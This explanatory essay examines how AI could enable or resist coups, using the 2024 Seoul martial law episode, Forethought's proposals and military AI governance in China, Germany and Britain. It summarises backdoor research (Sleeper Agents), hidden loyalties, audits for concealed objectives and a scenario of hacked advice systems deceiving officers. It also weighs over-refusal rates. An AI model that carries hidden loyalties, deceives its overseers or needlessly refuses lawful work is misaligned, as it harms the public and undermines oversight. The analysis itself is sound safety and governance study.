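The first premise fits what happened in Seoul, but people do not reliably stop coups. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and all of them relied on people to carry them out. Soldiers' reluctance protects a country mainly when they expect one another to refuse, as they do in mature democracies. Replacing soldiers with AI would therefore remove the most protection from those countries, which now have the least to fear from their armies.

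The second premise is a forecast. Forethought says that it depends on AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, and that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. But a leader could benefit from automation long before robots can drag lawmakers out of a building, because several of the people who refused in Seoul worked at desks. An automated system could do Colonel Kim's job, for example. If its designers had set it to approve every flight with a valid military code, the helicopters would have arrived at about 23:00.

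The evidence for hidden loyalties is still thin. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But the researchers did this openly, and a reaction to a date is much simpler than loyalty to a person in situations nobody has foreseen. Forethought accepts that secretly training a model to have such a loyalty would currently be very difficult, because it takes a lot of technical work and other employees would probably notice. That protection would weaken if AI systems replaced those employees.

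Exclusive access is harder to get while several companies compete, and the Pentagon already has eight suppliers for its classified networks. However, developers have good reasons not to publicly release their most dangerous tools, such as models that are very good at breaking into computers. Limiting such a tool to fewer people makes it harder for terrorists to get but easier for those few to abuse. Forethought proposes sharing dangerous capabilities with auditors and several branches of government, but not with everyone.

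The fourth premise holds only if the plotter's troops can prevent other forces from intervening. Forethought says coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions" under that condition. In an army of 100 battalions, a plotter who controls four can take the capital if the other 96 stay in their barracks, but he will probably lose if ten of them march against him. De Bruin's work on rival forces suggests that the outcome depends on whether anyone has a reason to fight back.

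AI could make other units more or less likely to resist a coup. Officers may be more willing to fire on machines than on fellow soldiers, which would make an autonomous force easier to resist. But plotters could use AI to keep other battalions from intervening. In one of Forethought's scenarios, they hack an advice system that most officers rely on and use it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

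Even if four battalions could take the capital, they could not run the country, which requires collecting taxes, keeping the power on and dealing with strikes. Forethought replies that AI workers could replace the strikers, but that would require automating much of the economy, which is far harder than securing a few loyal battalions.

### Would an army still need people?

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), the political scientist Jon Lindsay gives a reason to doubt that AI will replace the people who could refuse an order. He argues that AI works well in business partly because stable institutions let companies collect consistent data and agree on what counts as success. In war, enemies hide and deceive, and commanders may disagree about their goals. An army that uses more AI will therefore still depend heavily on human judgement and on the organisation around the machines.

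This is a good reason to doubt that machines could win a foreign war with nobody in charge, but it applies less to a coup. The plotters are in their own capital, with accurate maps, working phones and government records of where lawmakers live. Their aims for the first night are also fairly simple. They would still need people to make decisions when things went wrong, such as when lawmakers climbed over the Assembly's wall, as some did in Seoul. But it may be much easier for a president to find ten people he can trust with those decisions than a thousand who will carry them out.

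Rivals would also adapt. If one service had armed robots, the others would have good reason to buy jammers and robots of their own. Forethought agrees that different groups could keep one another in check if they all had similar AI, but it worries that one project could move years ahead of the rest within months if AI began to improve itself. Rivals would then have to adapt to weapons they might not know about.

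All of this may be wrong, or decades too early. Whether a precaution is still worth taking depends on the effort and risk it involves. Keeping better records takes little effort, but a model that refuses orders could get people killed.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when their users tell them to. They are especially concerned about agents that do government work. Unlike a human henchman, an agent that always obeyed its user would not be deterred by fear of prison.

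Forethought recommends a similar rule, which developers would have to train the models to follow. The Pentagon could require this training in its contracts and have its testers try to make the models break the law, and Congress could make both compulsory. Without a requirement, a developer that trains a model to refuse takes a commercial risk, since an American appeals court has counted trained refusals against a supplier.

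In the middle of a crisis, it can be hard to tell what the law requires. South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule that Yoon had done so unlawfully. Colonel Kim had 19 minutes to give his first answer. He could refuse without settling the constitutional question because nobody had given him a clear purpose for the flight. A model could fairly reliably apply a rule that flights need a clear purpose. It would do worse if the person making the request invented a terrorist attack, because it might have no way to check the claim.

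South Korea has struggled to write a refusal rule even for human soldiers. Article 25 of its law on military service tells soldiers to obey their superiors' official orders. In November 2025 the defence ministry suggested that soldiers be allowed to refuse clearly illegal orders without suffering for it. Opposition lawmakers feared that soldiers would abuse the rule and disrupt the chain of command. In February 2026 the ministry submitted wording that would let soldiers object when they disagreed about an order's legality. By June it was considering combining the two, so that a soldier would object first and could refuse only in certain cases, according to The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry considers ways to enable troops to challenge unlawful orders*.

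Two smaller changes have gone further. In April 2026 an appeals court held that public officials don't have to follow unlawful instructions, in a case about press guidance that Yoon had ordered his staff to write (Korea Herald, *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*). Parliament also passed a law requiring soldiers to study the constitution so that they can recognise an illegal order (Asia Today). Neither change covers what a soldier or a model should do when unsure whether an order is legal.

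### Ten thousand requests

A hypothetical example shows why people disagree about models that refuse requests. Officers send a model 10,000 requests, 5 of which are unlawful. The model refuses 90% of the unlawful requests and wrongly refuses 0.5% of the lawful ones.

- **unlawful requests blocked:** 5 × 0.9 = 4.5
- **lawful requests blocked:** 9,995 × 0.005 ≈ 50

This model looks faulty to a commander because about eleven of every twelve refusals are mistakes. Most of the 50 mistakes may be harmless, such as when someone has to reword a report. But one may affect a crew trying to identify an incoming missile, which is the kind of failure that worried the judges in the Anthropic case.

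Someone who fears abuse will notice the unlawful requests that get through, which average one in every 20,000 requests. An officer needs to succeed only once to get a list of protesters' home addresses, and he can reword a refused request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past the model, he would have a 52% chance of succeeding within seven attempts.

A stricter model would block more unlawful requests but also more lawful ones. If it blocked 99% of unlawful requests and 3% of lawful ones, it would stop nearly all 5 unlawful requests and wrongly refuse about 300 lawful ones.

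The same model would look very different during a coup, because far more of the requests would be unlawful. The second column below assumes that plotters and other officers make 200 requests, half of them unlawful, on the night of the coup.

| | Ordinary work | The night of a coup |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful requests | 9,995 | 100 |
| Unlawful requests | 5 | 100 |
| Lawful requests refused | About 50 | 0.5 |
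| Unlawful requests refused | 4.5 | 90 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | About 8% | Over 99% |

The model's refusals would be most reliable when they mattered most. But by then, officers would have spent years learning that a refusal is usually a mistake, and if the system had an override button, they would be in the habit of using it.

A better design might send doubtful requests to a second person. In ordinary work, the model would flag about 55 of the 10,000 requests. At ten minutes each, a military lawyer could review them in about nine hours. Lawful requests would go ahead after a delay. An officer who reworded a request seven times would attract attention. Missile defence and other urgent work would need an exception, which plotters would try to use.

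### More people, fewer weapons each

Forethought also suggests requiring several officials to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons. A bigger change of objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order. The weapons' software could require a digital signature from each official, much as a coded lock on a nuclear weapon requires a code. The Pentagon's engineers would build this check, and its testers would try to bypass it. Congress could name the signatories in a statute so that a president could not replace them with friends.

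The choice of signatories matters more than their number. Courts have convicted Yoon's defence minister and five senior commanders over the events in Seoul. If those six men had been the signatories, requiring all their signatures would probably not have stopped Yoon. At least one signatory should answer to someone other than the leader, such as a judge or the legislature. A US president would almost certainly challenge that requirement as an intrusion on his powers as commander-in-chief.

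Limiting how many autonomous weapons one person can command would also keep more people involved. Forethought proposes giving small groups of weapons to junior officers, so that a general would need many officers' cooperation to use a large force. With 1,000 drones and a limit of 50 per officer, the general would need 20 officers. If each had a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 would obey would be about 12%.

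But if 250 drones were enough to surround a parliament, the general would need just five of the 20 officers, and he would almost certainly find them. A limit on numbers therefore works best with a limit on place, such as keeping armed autonomous systems out of the capital. The defence secretary could impose both limits by directive, but only a statute would bind the secretary as well. Testers would have to check that one account could not take over another officer's drones. The armed forces would lose some speed, since 20 officers cannot coordinate a swarm as quickly as one controller.

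Forethought recommends using several suppliers to protect against hidden loyalties. If one company has corrupted its systems, the others' systems can oppose them. The Pentagon's buyers would enforce this, and they would have to check which AI models the suppliers use, because three drone makers that all design their software with the same model could share the same hidden loyalty or security flaw. The proposal is also in tension with Forethought's fourth premise. If a few battalions can be enough to stage a coup, a company that supplies a third of the force may be able to stage one by itself. Having several suppliers helps only if the rest of the force can detect the coup and respond. Hard-wired off-switches, which Forethought also recommends, could help because they don't rely on the model to behave as its developers intended.

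### Logs and audits

Better records might have settled some of the arguments about Seoul. Kwak said he had defied the order, but his subordinate said Kwak had passed it on to him over a secure phone. A log of orders to an AI system could show what each person had asked for and when, if nobody could secretly edit it.

One way to make a log tamper-resistant is to give each entry a hash, a short fingerprint like those RoundUp used to recognise files. Each new entry includes the previous entry's hash. If an officer alters the record of an order given at 22:50, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. He could recalculate every later hash, so somebody outside the command must also keep copies of the log. An inspector general and a congressional committee could each hold one.

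Logs are more useful for punishing a coup than for stopping one. South Korea's parliament voted to lift martial law in December 2024 just over two and a half hours after the president declared it, and an audit would have taken too long to help. Forethought therefore proposes that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. A false alarm would be embarrassing, and a plotter could try to cut the connection first, but an alert could reach the speaker of parliament while there was still time to act.

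Logs do not reveal a hidden loyalty that has not yet affected a model's behavior. To find one, Forethought recommends audits in which specialists examine the model's weights, training data and training code. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this approach by training a model to have a concealed aim and asking four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

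The result is encouraging, though all the teams knew they were looking for something, and the model wasn't cleverer than they were. It also shows how much an audit depends on access. A company might refuse to show outsiders its training data, which is a valuable secret. Forethought's fallback is to let the company's staff do the full audit while outsiders do a limited one, but that puts the most trust in people whose boss may be the suspect. The Pentagon could instead make full access a condition of buying a model for weapons.

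After an audit, the developer can take a hash of the weights and store it in several places. The Pentagon can then check that the model it installs is exactly the one the auditors examined. This check won't reveal anything the auditors missed.

A leader determined to seize power could abolish many of these safeguards first. Forethought still expects them to help because many people would take power only if an easy chance arose. That is plausible, although Yoon went ahead with a plan the trial court did not consider very sophisticated.

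The simplest of Forethought's proposals, which it calls more speculative, is to ban fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could deal with an insurrection. Congress could pass such a ban, and testers could check whether a weapon complies with it more easily than whether it obeys the law in general. But the ban would not protect desk jobs, which are likely to be automated first. Lawmakers could also keep people in a few of those jobs. Approving flights over a capital takes very few staff, and in Seoul one staff member delayed the helicopters for 40 minutes by asking what they were for.

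## How do other countries limit military use of AI?

An officer in China, Germany or Britain could also ask a model which phones were near a protest. The people who could stop the search differ by country, and in China nearly all of them answer to the Communist Party.

| | China | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commands the forces | Xi Jinping, as chairman of the party's Central Military Commission | The defence minister, or the chancellor if the country is attacked | The prime minister and cabinet, in the king's name |
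| Who holds the models and compute | Commercial labs build the best models, and the army runs copies on its own servers | Mostly private suppliers, with a state-owned company running military IT | Mostly private suppliers under contract |
| May the forces act at home? | Yes, if the party orders it | Only where the constitution expressly allows it | Yes, if ministers agree, usually without police powers |
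| What the legislature can see | Very little | Every armed mission abroad, which it must approve, and the files it demands in an inquiry | What ministers disclose, plus some secret intelligence for one small committee |

### China's party army

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) serves the Communist Party, and Xi commands it through the party's Central Military Commission. The state has a commission with the same name and members, but the party commission holds the real power, according to Li (2026), in *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges*. Xi's purges have cut the commission from seven members to two, as Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* reports. The only member left besides Xi is General Zhang Shengmin, who oversees discipline in the armed forces. In October 2026, the party promoted him to the Politburo, its top governing body.

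Zhang led a platoon before moving into political work, according to UA.News' *Zhang Shengmin joins Chinese Communist Party Politburo*. Chinese units from the regiment upwards normally have a **political commissar**, who ranks equally with the commander. The commander handles training and fighting, the commissar handles loyalty, discipline and promotions, and a party committee on which both sit makes the important decisions. In Feaver's terms, the commissar is a permanent police patrol. He could stop a commander from using an AI model against the party's wishes, but he would have no duty to protect the protesters.

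China's system is more accurately called party control than civilian control. Civilian control has to operate under law, and no Chinese court or voter can hold Xi to it, so the system deals with disobedient generals but not with unlawful orders from the top. The party also mixes civilians and soldiers, since a serving general now sits in the Politburo. Someone who cares only about whether soldiers obey civilians could still reasonably call this civilian control, because Xi is a civilian and the army has never overthrown the party. It is close to Huntington's subjective control, because the officers are party members who are supposed to share the party's aims.

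In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the demonstrators. His army went in under other officers, and a military court sent him to prison for five years.

Li cites an estimate that Xi has probably removed more than 100 senior commanders since 2022, but the purges are hard to interpret. Either many officers were shirking, or Xi punishes people for other reasons. Either way, the remaining generals have a motive to tell him what he wants to hear. AI may look like a way around them. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that China's leaders distrust their own chain of command and hope AI can support decisions. However, Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* warns that models built to fit party ideology could make military intelligence less objective. Xi might then get advice from AI that is also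 skewed toward what he wants to hear.

### What the Chinese army buys

**Military-civil fusion** is China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. The Belfer Center group notes that Chinese companies must also cooperate with state security agencies when asked. A Chinese AI lab in Anthropic's position would therefore have little chance of refusing.

Under the policy, the PLA still advertises for bids rather than simply taking what it wants, and its public notices are the best evidence of how it uses commercial AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

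In China, state-owned firms and research institutes with long ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) still win the most military AI work, according to CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, which examined 2,857 contract awards. But the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that private companies have won most of the contracts for tools built on DeepSeek, one of China's best-known model families. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a firm of 266 people. In February 2026 the PLA barred the firm from military contracts for a year for falsifying bids, according to QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (2026), so Chinese officers evidently also have trouble controlling their suppliers.

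The model labs may have no part in these deals. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights, so a contractor can install a model on a military server without asking them. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory wanted sixteen Nvidia H100 accelerators, a chip whose export the United States restricts, for research with DeepSeek and Alibaba models. They believe that commercial labs, not the government, build China's most capable models. The army still depends on the labs' skill, even though the party can command them.

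Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports that researchers linked to the Chinese military have also used American models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems. They collect the American model's answers and train a local model on them. The vendor can close an account it detects, but it has no contract with whoever later runs the local model.

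Two committees of the US House of Representatives reported in November 2026 that people associated with a Chinese military cyber unit had visited the headquarters of the AI developer Zhipu several times. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the unit and the company, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), but did not say what the visitors discussed. The committees' Republican chairmen want Americans to stop relying on Chinese models, so the committees' inferences need more caution than the purchase notices they quote. Those notices show what the army wanted but not whether it received or used it, and they omit secret purchases.

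The notices show little separation between the army's work abroad and its work at home. Probasco and colleagues found requests for face and gait recognition and for tools that recover deleted data, and some of the documents were aimed at internal security. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese police are also testing DeepSeek for video surveillance, though they mostly use it to draft documents. The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that deals with unrest, answers to the same commission as the army, and China has no equivalent of the Posse Comitatus Act to restrict the army's role in domestic policing.

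Some Chinese military researchers want limits on military AI because they worry that a model will attack the wrong target or escape the commander's control. Specialists at an artillery academy warned that a smaller DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, and several institutes want safeguards that preserve human authority. These concerns do not extend to using a model that correctly finds dissidents.

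### Germany's permission rule

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, allows the armed forces (the Bundeswehr) to act only to defend the country or in other cases it expressly permits. In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government must also get the approval of the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, for armed missions abroad, normally in advance.

A 2005 statute requires the government to state the mission's purpose, area, length, cost and maximum number of soldiers in its request. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, and can later call the troops home. In an emergency, the government may deploy troops before asking for approval.

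This gives legislators a vote that members of the US Congress often want but lack, though it covers soldiers better than software. If the Bundestag approves 300 soldiers for a mission in the Baltic, nothing in the list requires the government to say which model will sort their drone footage. If an analyst stays in Germany and uses a model to pick targets for an ally, it may be unclear whether any German soldier has been "deployed", because the test is whether German soldiers take part in an armed operation or can expect to.

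The Bundestag has other ways to find out how the military uses AI. A quarter of its defence committee's members can force an inquiry, so the opposition does not need the majority's consent. In Washington, the minority usually needs that consent to issue a subpoena. Any German soldier can also complain to a parliamentary commissioner without going through a superior. An analyst who thought her commander was misusing a model could report it this way, provided she knew enough about the misuse to complain.

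German soldiers also have more legal room to refuse orders. They must not obey an order that would involve committing a crime. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff refused to keep working on a military software project because he thought it might support the invasion of Iraq. A lower court demoted him, but in 2005 the Federal Administrative Court cleared him on grounds of conscience. The case is unusual, and an army could not function if such refusals were routine, but it shows that the right to refuse can extend to software work.

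### Jets over a protest camp, drones over an airport

At home, German soldiers may help the police with a natural disaster or an "especially grave accident", and the constitution has separate provisions for an armed uprising. The Constitutional Court has had to decide how far this goes:

- **2006:** It struck down a law that let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner, because the state may not kill innocent passengers to save others.
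- **2012:** It allowed soldiers to use military weapons at home, but only in an exceptional emergency of catastrophic proportions. Dangers that come from a crowd of demonstrators do not qualify.
- **2013:** It held that when a disaster threatens more than one state, the whole cabinet must decide, even if time is short.

These rulings did not settle when the military may provide less dramatic help. In 2007, Tornado jets photographed protest camps near the G8 summit at Heiligendamm, and the police received the images. The Greens went to court, arguing that the government should have asked parliament, and lost. In 2017 the Federal Administrative Court held that one jet's very low pass over a camp had interfered with freedom of assembly, and sent the case back to decide whether the flight had been justified. If the military used an AI model to search protesters' phone records instead, they might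 never notice and so never have a reason to sue.

A 2023 ruling on police software by Germany's Constitutional Court may offer people better protection. Laws in two German states had let police merge databases and search them for new connections. The court found both laws unconstitutional and treated the automated analysis as a separate intrusion from the original collection of the data, whereas the Pentagon's manual attaches most of its protections to collection. The ruling concerned the police, but the right it rests on binds every part of the German state, so the Bundeswehr would have trouble claiming that it can freely search data it already holds.

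Germany has loosened its rules on using soldiers against drones at home. Until 2026, soldiers who helped a state's police against a drone could not shoot it down or jam it, and the defence minister had to consult the interior minister before sending them. Under the government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), the defence ministry can now approve a state's request alone, and officials below the minister can make the decision. Soldiers may use weapons against the drone to prevent an especially grave accident. The governing parties passed the bill on 26 February 2026 with votes from the far-right AfD, according to Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026), and the chamber that represents the states let it through on 6 March.

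The 2006 objection mostly does not apply to drones, because they carry no passengers, and a minister cannot spend an hour deciding what to do about an object that will reach a runway in three minutes. Still, the need for speed has moved a decision away from elected politicians, as it did with American nuclear weapons in the 1950s. The change covers only requests from a single state. If a drone flew from Hamburg into Lower Saxony, the 2013 ruling might require the whole cabinet to decide, and the drone would probably land before it could.

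### Britain's conventions

Britain has no single constitutional document, and ministers command the armed forces under powers inherited from the Crown. No statute requires a parliamentary vote before they go to war. Tony Blair gave the House of Commons a vote on Iraq in 2003, and David Cameron accepted the result when MPs narrowly rejected strikes on Syria in 2013. Many people concluded that a convention of seeking the Commons' approval had formed. But Theresa May ordered strikes on Syria in 2018 without first holding a vote, and Rishi Sunak did the same in Yemen in 2024, so a prime minister can evidently ignore the convention.

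The main rules on AI are in **JSP 936**, a directive that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It turns the ethical principles of 2022 into instructions for the ministry's staff. Teams must assess the ethical risks of an AI system throughout its life, riskier projects need approval from more senior people, and each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI. JSP 936 covers more than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 because it also applies to software that only gives advice. But like the Pentagon's directive, it is internal policy, so a minister can rewrite it without asking Parliament, and someone whose data a model has searched would struggle to enforce it.

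Naming a responsible person also does not guarantee that this person can judge the AI's output. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, argue that American and Israeli operators formally approve each AI-generated target but often lack the time and information for real control. The paper relies heavily on press investigations. The British system may work better, but the public has no good way to check.

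British soldiers can help civilian bodies within the country under an arrangement called **military aid to the civil authorities**. A police force or another public body asks for help, usually because it lacks the people or equipment, and a defence minister decides whether to provide it. After the Manchester bombing in 2017, about 1,000 soldiers guarded sites such as power stations and government buildings so that armed police could patrol elsewhere. Soldiers on such duties normally have no more power of arrest than other citizens. The main exception was Northern Ireland, where troops served from 1969 to 2007 with special powers to stop, search and arrest people.

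This arrangement makes little distinction between a military analyst using an AI model and a soldier laying sandbags. If the police asked the military for help sorting phone records, a minister could approve it, and any protection would have to come from privacy law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The same argument could apply to a search by the military.

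In the UK, neither the defence committee nor the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has a vote like the Bundestag's. MPs on the defence committee can question ministers, but the government decides which officials attend. The ISC sees secret material, but the prime minister can keep sensitive passages out of its reports.

In Germany and Britain, suppliers have limited power to fill these gaps. In 2025 the Bundeswehr's IT company and Britain's defence ministry each ordered an isolated version of Google's cloud. That isolation would make it much harder for Google to cut them off than it was for Microsoft to cut off the Israeli unit.

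### One program, two users

The European Union's AI Act excludes AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor (Article 2(3)). The member states wanted to keep control of defence themselves. Britain has left the EU, so its defence ministry would be outside the Act even without this exclusion.

The important word is "exclusively". Suppose a company makes a program that finds faces in drone footage.

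1. If it sells the program only to the Bundeswehr for use on operations, the Act does not apply.
2. If it also sells the program to Hamburg's police, the company must make it comply with the Act. The Bundeswehr can still use its copy without following the Act's rules.
3. If the Bundeswehr lends its military version to the police for one weekend, the Act applies to what the police do with it, and the police must make sure that it complies.

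The AI Act thus restricts the police but not the military, the reverse of the Posse Comitatus Act. Germany's constitution partly fills this gap by restricting the military. The AI Act is weakest on national security, because an intelligence agency can run much the same search as a detective and call it national security work. The EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that a government cannot avoid EU privacy law merely by invoking national security when it requires phone companies to hand over data. The court has not yet ruled on how far that reasoning applies to the AI Act.

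### Would German limits help China?

Küsters and Conradie argue that Western limits on military AI are strategically defensible only if other countries make commitments that outsiders can verify. Otherwise the side that limits itself gives up an advantage and gets little in return. This objection is serious for a rule that slows targeting in a war, but much weaker for limits on domestic use, since China gains nothing if German soldiers may not track German demonstrators. The drone law falls in between, because the old limit left soldiers unable to jam aircraft that a foreign state might have sent.

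Germany has a modern army under a parliamentary veto, which is evidence against the claim that such a veto is unworkable. China shows that firm control of an army does not necessarily protect the public from it. But comparing three countries cannot prove that any of these rules prevents abuse. Germany's caution comes in large part from the Nazi period and its decades inside NATO, and the Bundeswehr might behave much the same under British rules. Nobody can assign constitutions at random, as the researchers in Cali did with military patrols.

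Britain and Germany have had no public dispute like Anthropic's, which could mean that their ministries behave well or that nobody has sued. South Korea is better evidence of what soldiers do under pressure, because its president ordered troops to enforce martial law in 2024.
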